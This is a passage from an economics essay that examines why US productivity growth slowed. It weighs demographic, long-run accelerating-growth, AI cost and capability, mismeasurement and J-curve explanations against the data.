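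The Baumol effect is also too gradual to explain much of the drop in American productivity growth around 2005. Spending moves between industries over decades, whereas growth dropped within a year or two. Goldin and colleagues found that changing industry shares explained very little of that drop. The effect better explains why growth drifted down between the 1950s and the end of the century.

### Smaller families and older workers

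Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, argues in *Fully Grown* (2020) that slower growth is mostly a result of economic success. Vollrath studies GDP per person instead of productivity. Its growth fell from about 2.25 percent a year in 1950–2000 to about 1 percent in 2000–16. Of the fall of 1.25 percentage points, Vollrath attributes roughly:

- 0.8 points to slower growth of human capital per person, meaning the amount of work people do and the skills they bring to it
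- 0.2 points to the shift of spending from goods to services
- 0.25 points to less movement of workers between jobs, firms and places

The largest item comes mainly from changes in birth rates. When families become smaller, there are at first fewer children for each working adult, so GDP per person rises faster. Decades later, the large older generations retire and fewer young workers replace them. According to a summary of the argument published by LSE, the baby boomers gave growth a large one-time boost when they entered the workforce with more schooling than their parents, making it about 1.25 percentage points faster around 1990 than just after the war. Schooling also cannot keep rising at the same pace once most young people finish school and many go to university.

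If output per hour grows 1.5 percent a year and hours worked per person grow 0.5 percent, GDP per person grows about 2 percent. If hours per person instead fall 0.5 percent a year because more people are retired, GDP per person grows only about 1 percent, even though technology and productivity are improving as fast as before.

Vollrath regards most of these changes as good. People had smaller families as they became richer and women gained more control over their lives, and they spent more on services because they already owned plenty of goods. According to a review in the Australian magazine Inside Story, this implies that the slowdown would have happened whatever governments and central banks did. Summers's theory of weak demand implies the opposite. The evidence does not completely separate the two explanations, because some of the fall in hours worked per person after 2008 came from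 the recession rather than ageing.

Vollrath's breakdown is a persuasive account of living standards, and it broadly agrees with Charles Jones's finding that education and rising employment supplied a large part of postwar growth. It is much less informative about technology, because TFP growth already excludes changes in hours and workforce skill. Ageing therefore cannot directly explain slow TFP growth.

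Vollrath's choice of periods also makes the productivity slowdown look small, because each period mixes fast years with slow ones. The official averages imply that TFP growth fell by only 0.4 percentage points between 1950–2000 and 2000–16, compared with 1.3 points between 1997–2005 and 2005–18. Demography explains much of why living standards rose more slowly after 2000 than in the previous half-century, but little of the sudden fall in productivity growth in the mid-2000s.

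### The long 2 percent trend

American GDP per person has grown by close to 2 percent a year since about 1870. Over that time the country replaced steam with electricity, horses with cars, and paper files with computers, and it went through the Great Depression and two world wars. On a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, the series looks almost straight. Many economists take this steadiness as a reason to doubt both stagnation and a coming explosion of growth. Estimates vary with the data and the period. Boppart and Klenow's figure for the past 200 years is 1.5 percent.

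The trend does show that major inventions can arrive without permanently raising the growth rate of GDP per person. Electricity and computing each brought some years of faster growth, and then growth returned to about its earlier rate. One explanation is that the growth from any technology eventually fades, so an economy needs a steady supply of major inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. Anyone who forecasts that a new technology will lift growth well above 2 percent for decades therefore needs a reason to expect it to differ from electricity and computing.

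A recent slowdown in growth would be hard to see on the chart. If GDP per person grows 1 percent a year for 20 years instead of 2 percent, it ends up 18 percent lower, which is a serious loss. But on a logarithmic chart covering a twentyfold rise, that gap takes up only about a fifteenth of the height.

The line also doesn't prove that the percentage growth rate is constant. Philippon fitted two curves to American GDP per person since 1890, one with constant percentage growth and one whose yearly gains increase steadily. The second curve fitted slightly better. The constant-percentage curve missed the final value, about $60,000 in 2010 prices, by about $8,000.

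GDP per person can grow steadily even while TFP growth falls. In Charles Jones's accounting, most postwar growth came from temporary sources such as rising education, and these may have kept the trend close to 2 percent.

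## The view that technological progress is accelerating

Some people who believe that technological progress is accelerating regard the steady growth of income per person in the richest economies, which goes back only about 150 years, as a pause in a longer acceleration. They also point to computing and AI, which have improved far faster than the economy as a whole. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) contrasts the steady period with the past 10,000 years, over which the growth rate of total world output has risen greatly.

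### Growth over ten thousand years

The economist Michael Kremer explains the long acceleration by a feedback loop between people and ideas. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. For most of history, better methods of farming then fed more people instead of making people richer, and the larger population produced still more inventions. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, writes the loop as two equations:

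**growth rate of technology = research productivity per person × population**

**growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ land's share of output**

The second equation divides by land's share because land is the input that people cannot increase. If land's share is a third, technology growth of 0.1 percent a year can support population growth of 0.3 percent. Together the equations imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and the population becomes infinite within 2,000 years. Under exponential growth, each doubling would take the same time.

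The table compares Kremer's population data with this prediction, scaled to match the growth rate after 1700. Each growth rate is the average until the next date in Kremer's data.

| Year | Population, millions | Growth, percent a year | Predicted growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
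| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.64 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.42 |

The prediction is roughly right for most of two thousand years. It is less accurate for earlier dates, giving 0.03 percent for 1000 BCE, while the data show 0.14 percent. The early data are also very uncertain. Scholars have estimated prehistoric populations by multiplying the inhabited area by the density of modern hunter-gatherers, so some of the growth may reflect people moving into empty land rather than inventing anything.

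Other evidence supports both halves of the loop. Kremer compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster growth in technology and population, as the theory predicts. But there are few such societies, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The economists Ashraf and Galor tested the other half by comparing countries in the years 1–1500. They found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

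Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the past as a few long periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps in the growth rate. World output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. After another jump of similar size, output might double in weeks or days. This extrapolation is based on only two jumps, and the pattern does not explain what would cause a third.

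In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fits one smooth accelerating curve to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. Roodman takes this as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as boom, not as a forecast.

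Roodman's checks are evidence against a single smooth growth curve. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier data and compared its predictions with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, which suggests that industrialization was a real break, as Hanson's account implies. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions.

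The evidence from Roodman and Kremer is also not independent. Most people lived close to subsistence until 1800, so estimates of world output before then are mostly population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, for instance, is 4 million people at $400 each.

### Why the world left the curve

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a curve like Kremer's and calculated, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population on that date was a little over 8 billion. Population growth had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and halved by 2020.

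The loop broke because families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Better technology still raises output, but this now makes people richer instead of increasing the population, so the number of inventors no longer grows in proportion to output. Davidson uses this change, called the demographic transition, to reconcile constant growth at the frontier with thousands of years of acceleration.

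Growth in world output slowed less than growth in population, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. Roodman's curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, up from $74 trillion in 2019, which would take growth of about 11 percent a year. Roodman's newer paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls it reasonable to expect world growth to settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, as population growth slows and fewer countries have much catching up to do. The paper tests that expectation against the long historical record.

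Kremer's first equation also conflicts with productivity data from 1950 to 1990. World population more than doubled over that period, so technology should have been growing more than twice as fast by 1990, but total factor productivity (TFP) growth in rich countries was flat or falling. Kremer therefore also considers Charles Jones's version, in which discoveries become harder to make as ideas accumulate. If each inventor adds a constant amount to technology rather than a constant percentage, the population growth rate rises with population to the power of two thirds. Doubling the population then raises its growth rate by 59 percent instead of 100 percent. So growth could have accelerated throughout history even as ideas got harder to find, as long as each improvement in technology led to more people.

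The long record is good evidence that growth rates can rise a great deal, which counts against treating 2 percent growth as fixed. But it is poor evidence that progress is accelerating now, because the data since the 1960s don't fit the pattern of accelerating growth. Models in which AI produces explosive growth usually restore the feedback between output and research by assuming that output can be used to build machines that do the work of researchers.

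### Cheaper computing and equipment

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil found a more recent acceleration in computing and extended it to all technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that progress keeps getting faster because people use each generation of tools to design the next. When one way of computing neared its limits, engineers moved to another, from mechanical switches to vacuum tubes and then to transistors. He predicts that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

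Nordhaus estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that computer performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion over calculation by hand, depending on the standard used. The pace changed sharply around the Second World War. But Kurzweil's claim is about technology as a whole, and a quarter of the way through the century American TFP is growing more slowly than it did in the 1950s and 1960s.

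Both can be true because, by Hulten's theorem, a gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP only in proportion to that activity's weight. Suppose people spend 0.1 percent of GDP on some item and would not buy more of it at any lower price. If its price halves, they save 0.05 percent of GDP. If it becomes free, they save 0.1 percent, which is the most that improvements in making it can save them.

Buyers usually respond to lower prices by buying more, which makes the gain larger. If the price halves every year and people buy so much more that spending stays at 0.1 percent of GDP, the economy gains about 0.07 percent every year. The effect is still small, but it lasts as long as people keep finding new uses. For an industry with sales of 1.5 percent of GDP and productivity growth of 20 percent a year, the gain would be 0.3 percentage points a year. Computing raised aggregate growth around 2000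 because it was improving quickly and spending on it had become substantial.

Equipment as a whole has a much larger weight. Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell, in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997), found that the quality-adjusted price of American equipment fell about 3 percent a year relative to consumer goods between 1954 and 1990. Firms could therefore buy more or better machines for the same sacrifice of consumption. In their model, equipment earns 17 percent of income and labour 70 percent, so improvement of 3.2 percent a year in equipment adds:

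(0.17 ÷ 0.70) × 3.2 = 0.8 percentage points a year to output per hour

This was nearly 60 percent of the growth in output per hour. The calculation divides by labour's share because higher output lets firms invest in more capital.

The work of Greenwood and colleagues supports the case for acceleration by showing how much technological progress TFP can miss when growth accounting credits better machines to capital. But output per hour includes those gains, and it also slowed after 1973. They also found that progress outside equipment had been weak since the early 1970s, so crediting more growth to machines made the slowdown elsewhere look worse. Since 2000, progress in equipment has also faded, given the sharp slowdown that Foerster and colleagues found in durable goods, which include most equipment.

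### New combinations, better instruments and long delays

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, answered Gordon and Cowen in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They argue that innovation mostly means combining existing ideas in new ways, so inventors do not run out of material. A navigation app, for example, combines satellite positioning, phones, digital maps and reports from other drivers. Doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. Digital technology also lets many more people see existing ideas and try combining them.

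The arithmetic is correct, but the number of possible combinations has probably never limited growth. Someone has to find the few good ones and make them work. The economist Martin Weitzman, whose theory Brynjolfsson and McAfee use, concluded that growth is eventually limited by the capacity to develop ideas rather than by the supply of them. The rapid growth in research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured fits this account. If AI could test combinations with little effort, it would relax that limit.

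Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, puts more weight on tools, arguing that technology helps science at least as much as science helps technology. The telescope and the microscope let people see things that thought alone could not have revealed, and X-ray images of crystals later helped biologists work out the structure of DNA. Scientists now have cheap gene sequencing, enormous computing power and automated laboratories, so Mokyr expects discoveries to come faster. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't imply when discoveries will speed up. Instruments also improved greatly between 1970 and 2015, yet research productivity in medicine and farming still fell in most of Bloom and colleagues' cases, though it might have fallen further without the better instruments.

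New technology can also take decades to affect productivity, as Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electricity companies opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving American factory machinery. Their share reached about half around 1920. Factories had been built around a single steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to each machine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when every machine had its own motor, because managers could then use lighter single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to do this, so the change had to wait for new buildings.

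Manufacturing TFP growth rose by about 5 percentage points in the 1920s, and David linked roughly half of the rise to the spread of electric motors. This example is strong evidence that productivity figures can be weak despite an important new technology. In the productivity J-curve described by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, measured productivity may even fall at first, while firms reorganize.

For computing, though, the delay seems to be over. Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David predicted in effect that the productivity gains would come, and they did between 1996 and 2004, but then they faded. Expecting a second wave of gains from the same computers requires a further reason. A delay is more plausible for AI because firms have used it widely for only a few years.

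Anyone can explain away a disappointing figure by citing a lag with no end date, so Brynjolfsson deserves credit for making a bet with Gordon. According to McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the end of 2029. Output per hour in nonfarm business grew 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, so about 0.8 percent a year from then on would be enough. Brynjolfsson may well win, but that would not show that TFP has accelerated, because output per hour also rises when firms invest more. The 1.8 percent threshold is below the postwar average.

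In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy looked for technological waves in American patents since 1840. They identified breakthroughs by the patents' wording, as Fort and colleagues later did. Their index of breakthroughs rises in the 1880s with electricity and transport, in the 1920s and 1930s with chemicals and electricity, and again after 1980 with computers and communications.

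The last wave is the best evidence here that invention itself picked up after 1980. It fits poorly with TFP growth, which was slow before 1996 and after 2004. One reason may be that new vocabulary is an imperfect sign of a patent's importance. Software and telecoms patents share many new words, and American courts made patents easier to defend in the 1980s, which encouraged companies to file more. Breakthroughs in one broad field may also have left most of the economy unchanged.

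### The falling price of AI

Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, they report that this price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

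The fall is fastest when a score is new. It starts at 66 percent a quarter and slows to 32 percent after two years, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

Other estimates of the price decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from more than 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality, which fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models produce much more reasoning text for each task. The quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

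All these studies find that a fixed level of AI performance is quickly getting cheaper. None measures how much that performance is worth to the economy, and how fast its price falls is a poor guide to its value. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of AI has fallen 54 times as fast as the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973. If they are comparing compound rates, electricity became only about 5 percent cheaper each year, yet it transformed factories and homes.

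Hulten's theorem gives a rough idea of AI's direct effect. Suppose buyers spend 0.1 percent of GDP on AI and its price falls 13-fold in a year. If they use the same amount, they save about 0.09 percent of GDP. If they use 13 times as much, so that spending stays at 0.1 percent, the gain is about 0.26 percent. With Zhu's rate of price decline and constant spending, the gain is only 0.07 percent. For the effect to be larger, people would have to spend much more on AI, or AI would have to make other industries more inventive, which a price index for AI cannot measure.

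### AI models that improve faster

AI has also become more capable, and by some measures it has been improving faster. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on this index rose by 14 points a year. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among models that don't, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was a measure that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not recently been training their models for these conditions.

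A more dramatic change appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely continuations.

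*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to this record of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

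The earlier rate is a misleading baseline. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. The models became much better over that time, but the gains came from later stages of training, which loss does not measure. Kaplan (2026) lists the same omission in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Epoch AI's index therefore shows the acceleration in 2024, while loss shows it 17 months later.

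The recent fall may also partly reflect catching up. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the line would not stay as steep. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this worry, doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. A few more models should show whether the new rate lasts.

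AI is improving very quickly, and probably faster than it was three years ago. But prices, test scores and loss measure the progress of one technology, and they would look the same even if no firm outside the AI industry had yet become more productive.

### Why has TFP growth not risen?

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the American private nonfarm business sector has stayed well below its rates during the postwar decades and the computing boom. One would expect it to have risen if technological progress as a whole had accelerated.

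One possible answer is that the statistics understate the gains. This could hide an acceleration only if the understatement has grown, because an error of constant size would lower measured growth equally in every period.

Rapid progress in a small part of the economy may also have coincided with slower progress elsewhere. Suppose that TFP growth rises from 5 percent a year to 15 percent in an industry that makes up 5 percent of the economy, and falls from 1 percent to half a percent in the rest. Aggregate TFP growth stays at about 1.2 percent. Progress in that industry is three times as fast, but most people work in industries that are improving half as fast as before. This pattern fits the late twentieth century better than the years since 2004, because Fernald found that the later slowdown was worst in the industries that make information technology or use it most, where an acceleration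 led by computing should have appeared first.

A delay before productivity gains appear is easier to defend for AI than for computing. Daniel Rock, an economist who works with Brynjolfsson and McAfee, thinks that any effect of AI already visible in the figures comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up. If he is right, technological progress may already be accelerating, but the productivity data cannot yet confirm it.

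## Do the official statistics miss the gains?

American statistics probably understate growth. Goldin and colleagues estimate that the statistics missed about 1 percentage point of labour productivity growth a year around 2000 and 1.2 points around 2010. An error can make growth appear to slow only if it gets larger, and by these estimates this one grew by only about 0.2 points. Such an error grows if statisticians get worse at measuring some product, or if people spend more on products that were always badly measured.

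Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) point out in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* that measurement was already poor in earlier decades. Statisticians added video recorders and mobile phones to the American consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had fallen by roughly 80 percent. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, which reviewed the index for Congress, estimated the missed quality change in new goods at 0.5 percent a year or more.

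### Vanished products

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so if they overstate inflation, they understate growth. Measuring inflation is easy when shops sell the same products as last year. When a manufacturer releases a better model, statisticians have to estimate how much of the price pays for the improvement. When a product disappears because a rival has replaced it, they often assume that its price changed in line with the prices of surviving products. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) argues that this assumption misses growth, because a product that drives out another is usually much better value.

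In their example, 80 percent of products stay the same and become 4 percent dearer. Manufacturers improve another 10 percent of products, whose prices fall 6 percent after allowing for quality. Rivals replace the last 10 percent with better products, and the quality-adjusted price again falls 6 percent. The statisticians leave this last group out:

- True inflation: (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × −6) = 2.0 percent
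- Measured inflation: (8/9 × 4) + (1/9 × −6) = 2.9 percent

If total spending grows 4 percent, real output grows 2 percent, but the statisticians report 1.1 percent.

To estimate the actual error, Aghion and colleagues used market shares. If new producers offer better value, customers move to them and existing producers lose share. The size of the hidden improvement depends on how readily customers switch, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution:

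**missing growth = percentage fall in existing producers' market share ÷ (elasticity of substitution − 1)**

If existing producers lose 1 percent of their share in a year and the elasticity is 3, the statistics have missed about 0.5 percent of growth. Aghion and colleagues had no sales figures for most products, so they used employment at almost all private workplaces outside farming, and counted a new workplace only after five years, to give it time to grow. Their results are below, in percent a year. Their TFP figures are higher than those given earlier because they include the contribution of research and express TFP in terms of the labour it saves.

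| Period | Official TFP growth | Missing growth | Corrected TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–95 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| 2006–13 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.63 |

Official growth fell by 1.70 percentage points after 2005 and corrected growth fell by 1.53, so missing growth explains about a tenth of the slowdown. That share rises to about a quarter if the estimate uses payroll instead of employment. If the estimate counts new workplaces from the day they open, missing growth falls after 2005, and the corrected slowdown is slightly larger than the official one.

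Hotels, restaurants and shops account for more than 60 percent of the missing growth, perhaps because national chains were opening branches in new places. Manufacturing accounts for almost none, but the method is weakest there because it assumes that firms launch new products only by opening new workplaces. Many factories add products without doing so.

### Computers, imports and shale oil

Official prices for information technology suggest that progress in computing nearly stopped. The price index for business investment in information technology fell 6.1 percent a year in 1995–2004 but only 1.4 percent a year in 2004–14. Byrne and colleagues found parts of this implausible, such as the official index for personal computers, which implied that from 2010 computers at a given price had stopped improving.

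They replaced the official prices with indexes from more detailed research. For computers and related equipment, the error in the official figures had grown from 8 percentage points a year to 12. This increase gives little support to the mismeasurement argument, because by then the United States made few computers. Computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 percent of American business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014. When a firm buys an imported computer and statisticians underestimate its quality, they understate investment and imports by the same amount, so GDP is about right.

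Byrne and colleagues also corrected the prices of software and specialized equipment and added types of intangible capital that the national accounts omit, such as training. Together these changes raise labour productivity growth by 0.49 points a year in 1995–2004 but only 0.18 in 2004–14, so the slowdown increases from 1.8 points to 2.1. The TFP slowdown hardly changes, because a better machine counts both as more output when a firm makes it and as more capital when another firm uses it.

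Several smaller errors did make the slowdown look worse than it was. Fracking let companies extract oil and gas from poor deposits, but the productivity figures are not adjusted for the deposits' lower quality. Around 2000, firms saved money by switching to cheaper foreign suppliers, but the import price index left out most of the saving, which made GDP growth look too fast during the boom. Correcting for these errors, and for online shopping and faster internet connections, reduces the slowdown by about 0.2 percentage points. On balance, the labour productivity slowdown is still slightly larger than in the official figures, and the TFP slowdown is slightly smaller.

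After 2004, growth also slowed in industries where output is fairly easy to measure, such as retailing, utilities and most manufacturing. By contrast, the slowdown after 1973 was concentrated in industries whose output was poorly measured, as the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994. Measurement errors are therefore a more plausible explanation for part of the weak growth of the 1970s and 1980s than for the slowdown after 2004.

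### Free digital services

Search engines, online maps and social networks are free to use, so GDP includes little of their value beyond the advertising that pays for them. If their value grew enough after 2004, people's lives could have kept improving at the old rate while measured growth slowed.

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much value would have to be missing from the official statistics to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing as it did in 1995–2004, American GDP in 2015 would have been about 15 percent higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 a person. Syverson then updated earlier estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Four studies of the demand for broadband implied a surplus of $17 billion to $132 billion in 2015, at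 most 5 percent of the missing output.

A method based on time gives a much larger figure. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow argued that people mainly give up leisure to use the internet, and estimated that its benefits could be worth up to 3 percent of income, if income includes the value of leisure. Syverson took all 10.8 hours a day that the average American spends on neither work nor personal care, and valued them at the average after-tax wage. Adding disposable income gives $128,400 a person, and 3 percent of that is about $3,850. After subtracting the benefit that already existed in 2004, the national total is $842 billion. This is generous, since people spend many of those hours on chores, but the result is still less than a third of the missing output.

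Other evidence also counts against a large hidden gain:

- Labour productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries after 2004. The slowdown was no larger where more households had broadband, or where the industries producing digital technology made up more of the economy.
- The American industries that make and supply digital technology grew 64 percent in real terms between 2004 and 2015. To account for all the missing output, they would have had to grow almost fivefold.
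- If companies were paying staff to make products that they gave away, national income should have risen above measured output through higher wages. Income did exceed output, but the gap opened in 1998, during the boom, and came from profits.

Byrne and colleagues raise the more basic objection that GDP has never counted the enjoyment people get from their own time, whether they spend it watching free videos or playing football with their children. They cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh that would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to business productivity growth if the gain belonged in that measure. That is a substantial gain in well-being, but the slowdown was about six times as large.

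Surveys can measure the value of free services without relying on wages. In experiments published in 2019, Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a time, and paid some of them to do it. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give up the site for a month. Brynjolfsson, Collis and others later proposed a measure called GDP-B, which adds such benefits to GDP, and estimated that including Facebook would raise American growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year. A service can be worth hundreds of dollars a year to each user and still add little to growth, because only the yearly increase in its value counts toward growth.

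### Profits booked abroad and the total error

US GDP misses some American output because companies shift profits abroad to reduce their taxes. A company may develop software in California, sell the rights cheaply to its own subsidiary in a tax haven, and book the licence fees there. Fatih Guvenen and colleagues used confidential surveys of multinational companies to reassign such profits to the United States. They found that profit shifting had lowered measured labour productivity growth by 0.05 percentage points a year in 1994–2004 but not in 2004–16, so correcting for it makes the slowdown between the two periods slightly larger.

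Goldin and colleagues, who report that result, added up the main errors. The first two columns are in percentage points a year, and a positive figure there means that the official statistics understated American growth.

| Source of error | Around 2000 | Around 2010 | Part of the slowdown explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of consumer goods and services | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Prices of investment goods | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
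| Vanished products | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Switching to foreign suppliers | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Profits booked abroad | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Intangible investment | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.99 | 1.20 | 0.21 |

Most of the increase comes from internet access, mobile phone service and streaming, where both the price error and spending grew. A constant error usually matters little. For example, medical services grew from 9.8 to 12.2 percent of GDP with an unchanged price error of 0.76 points a year, but this explains only about 0.02 points of the slowdown.

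The total is about an eighth of the 1.61-point slowdown and is very uncertain. Goldin and colleagues also cite a 2020 estimate by Leonard Nakamura that the error grew by one percentage point between the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. If that is right, mismeasurement explains much more of the slowdown, but most other evidence points to a small effect.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson propose that official statistics first understate the productivity growth from a general-purpose technology and later overstate it. To benefit from the technology, firms have to train staff and redesign their work. This builds intangible capital, but accountants treat most of the cost as an ordinary expense. Statisticians would count an office as output if employees spent a year building it, but when employees spend a year reorganizing the company, statisticians count their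 hours and not what they produced.

Suppose each of a firm's 100 workers makes one unit of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them redesign the work around new software. From year 3 everyone makes goods again, and the new methods add four units a year.

| Year | Goods | Redesign work | True output | Labour | Use of intangible capital | Measured TFP | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
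| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 104 | 100 | 4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Measured TFP is goods divided by labour. It falls 10 percent in year 1 because the statistics omit the redesign work, then jumps 16 percent in year 3 because they omit the capital that work created. True TFP never changes, because the firm only gives up some goods early to make more later. Plotted over time, the gap between measured and true TFP is shaped like a J.

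The same reasoning for a whole economy gives the error in any year:

**true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (intangible investment's share of output × its extra growth) − (intangible capital's share of income × its extra growth)**

"Extra growth" means growth beyond that of other output or other inputs. Early on, investment is rising quickly and there is little intangible capital, so the investment term is larger and measured growth is too low. Once investment levels off, the capital is still growing, so measured growth is too high.

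Economists can't observe this intangible capital directly, so they infer it from stock prices. If each extra dollar of software goes with an extra $3 of company value, investors may be counting $2 of trained staff and new methods that the accounts leave out. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) uses this approach to adjust TFP for the intangible capital that accompanies computer hardware and software. Its adjusted figure for American TFP at the end of 2017 is 15.9 percent higher than the official one.

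The official statistics miss a great deal of progress, but this does not explain the slowdown. As Goldin and colleagues note, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found a larger error in 1995–2004 than in 2005–17, so correcting for it makes the slowdown larger.

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. Software alone caused official figures to understate American TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year. The errors in France, Germany, Britain and Japan were much smaller, so the J-curve cannot account for most of the slowdown there. The study cannot show whether the American error was larger than before the slowdown, because its data begin after the slowdown started.

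All these estimates rely on investors valuing companies correctly. A high share price can also reflect market power or too much optimism, and either would look like intangible capital. Bounfour and colleagues also had to estimate each company's software from industry averages and used a Japanese survey to estimate spending on software subscriptions in all five countries.

### Could the J-curve excuse any weak figure?

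In August 2026, Syverson wrote for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, that J-curves for earlier technologies could hold down measured productivity for well over a decade. Persistently slow growth would therefore not show that AI was having no effect. But unless the theory says when the lag should end, no period of slow growth can disprove it.

The theory is easier to test if its supporters say how much unmeasured investment firms are making. To hide 1 percentage point of growth every year for ten years, that investment would have to rise by roughly 10 percent of output, and by even more once the growing stock of intangible capital counted as an input. The investment includes training staff and redesigning jobs, so surveys of firms should show many more employees and consultants doing that work. If they showed only a small increase, the J-curve could hide only a small amount of growth.

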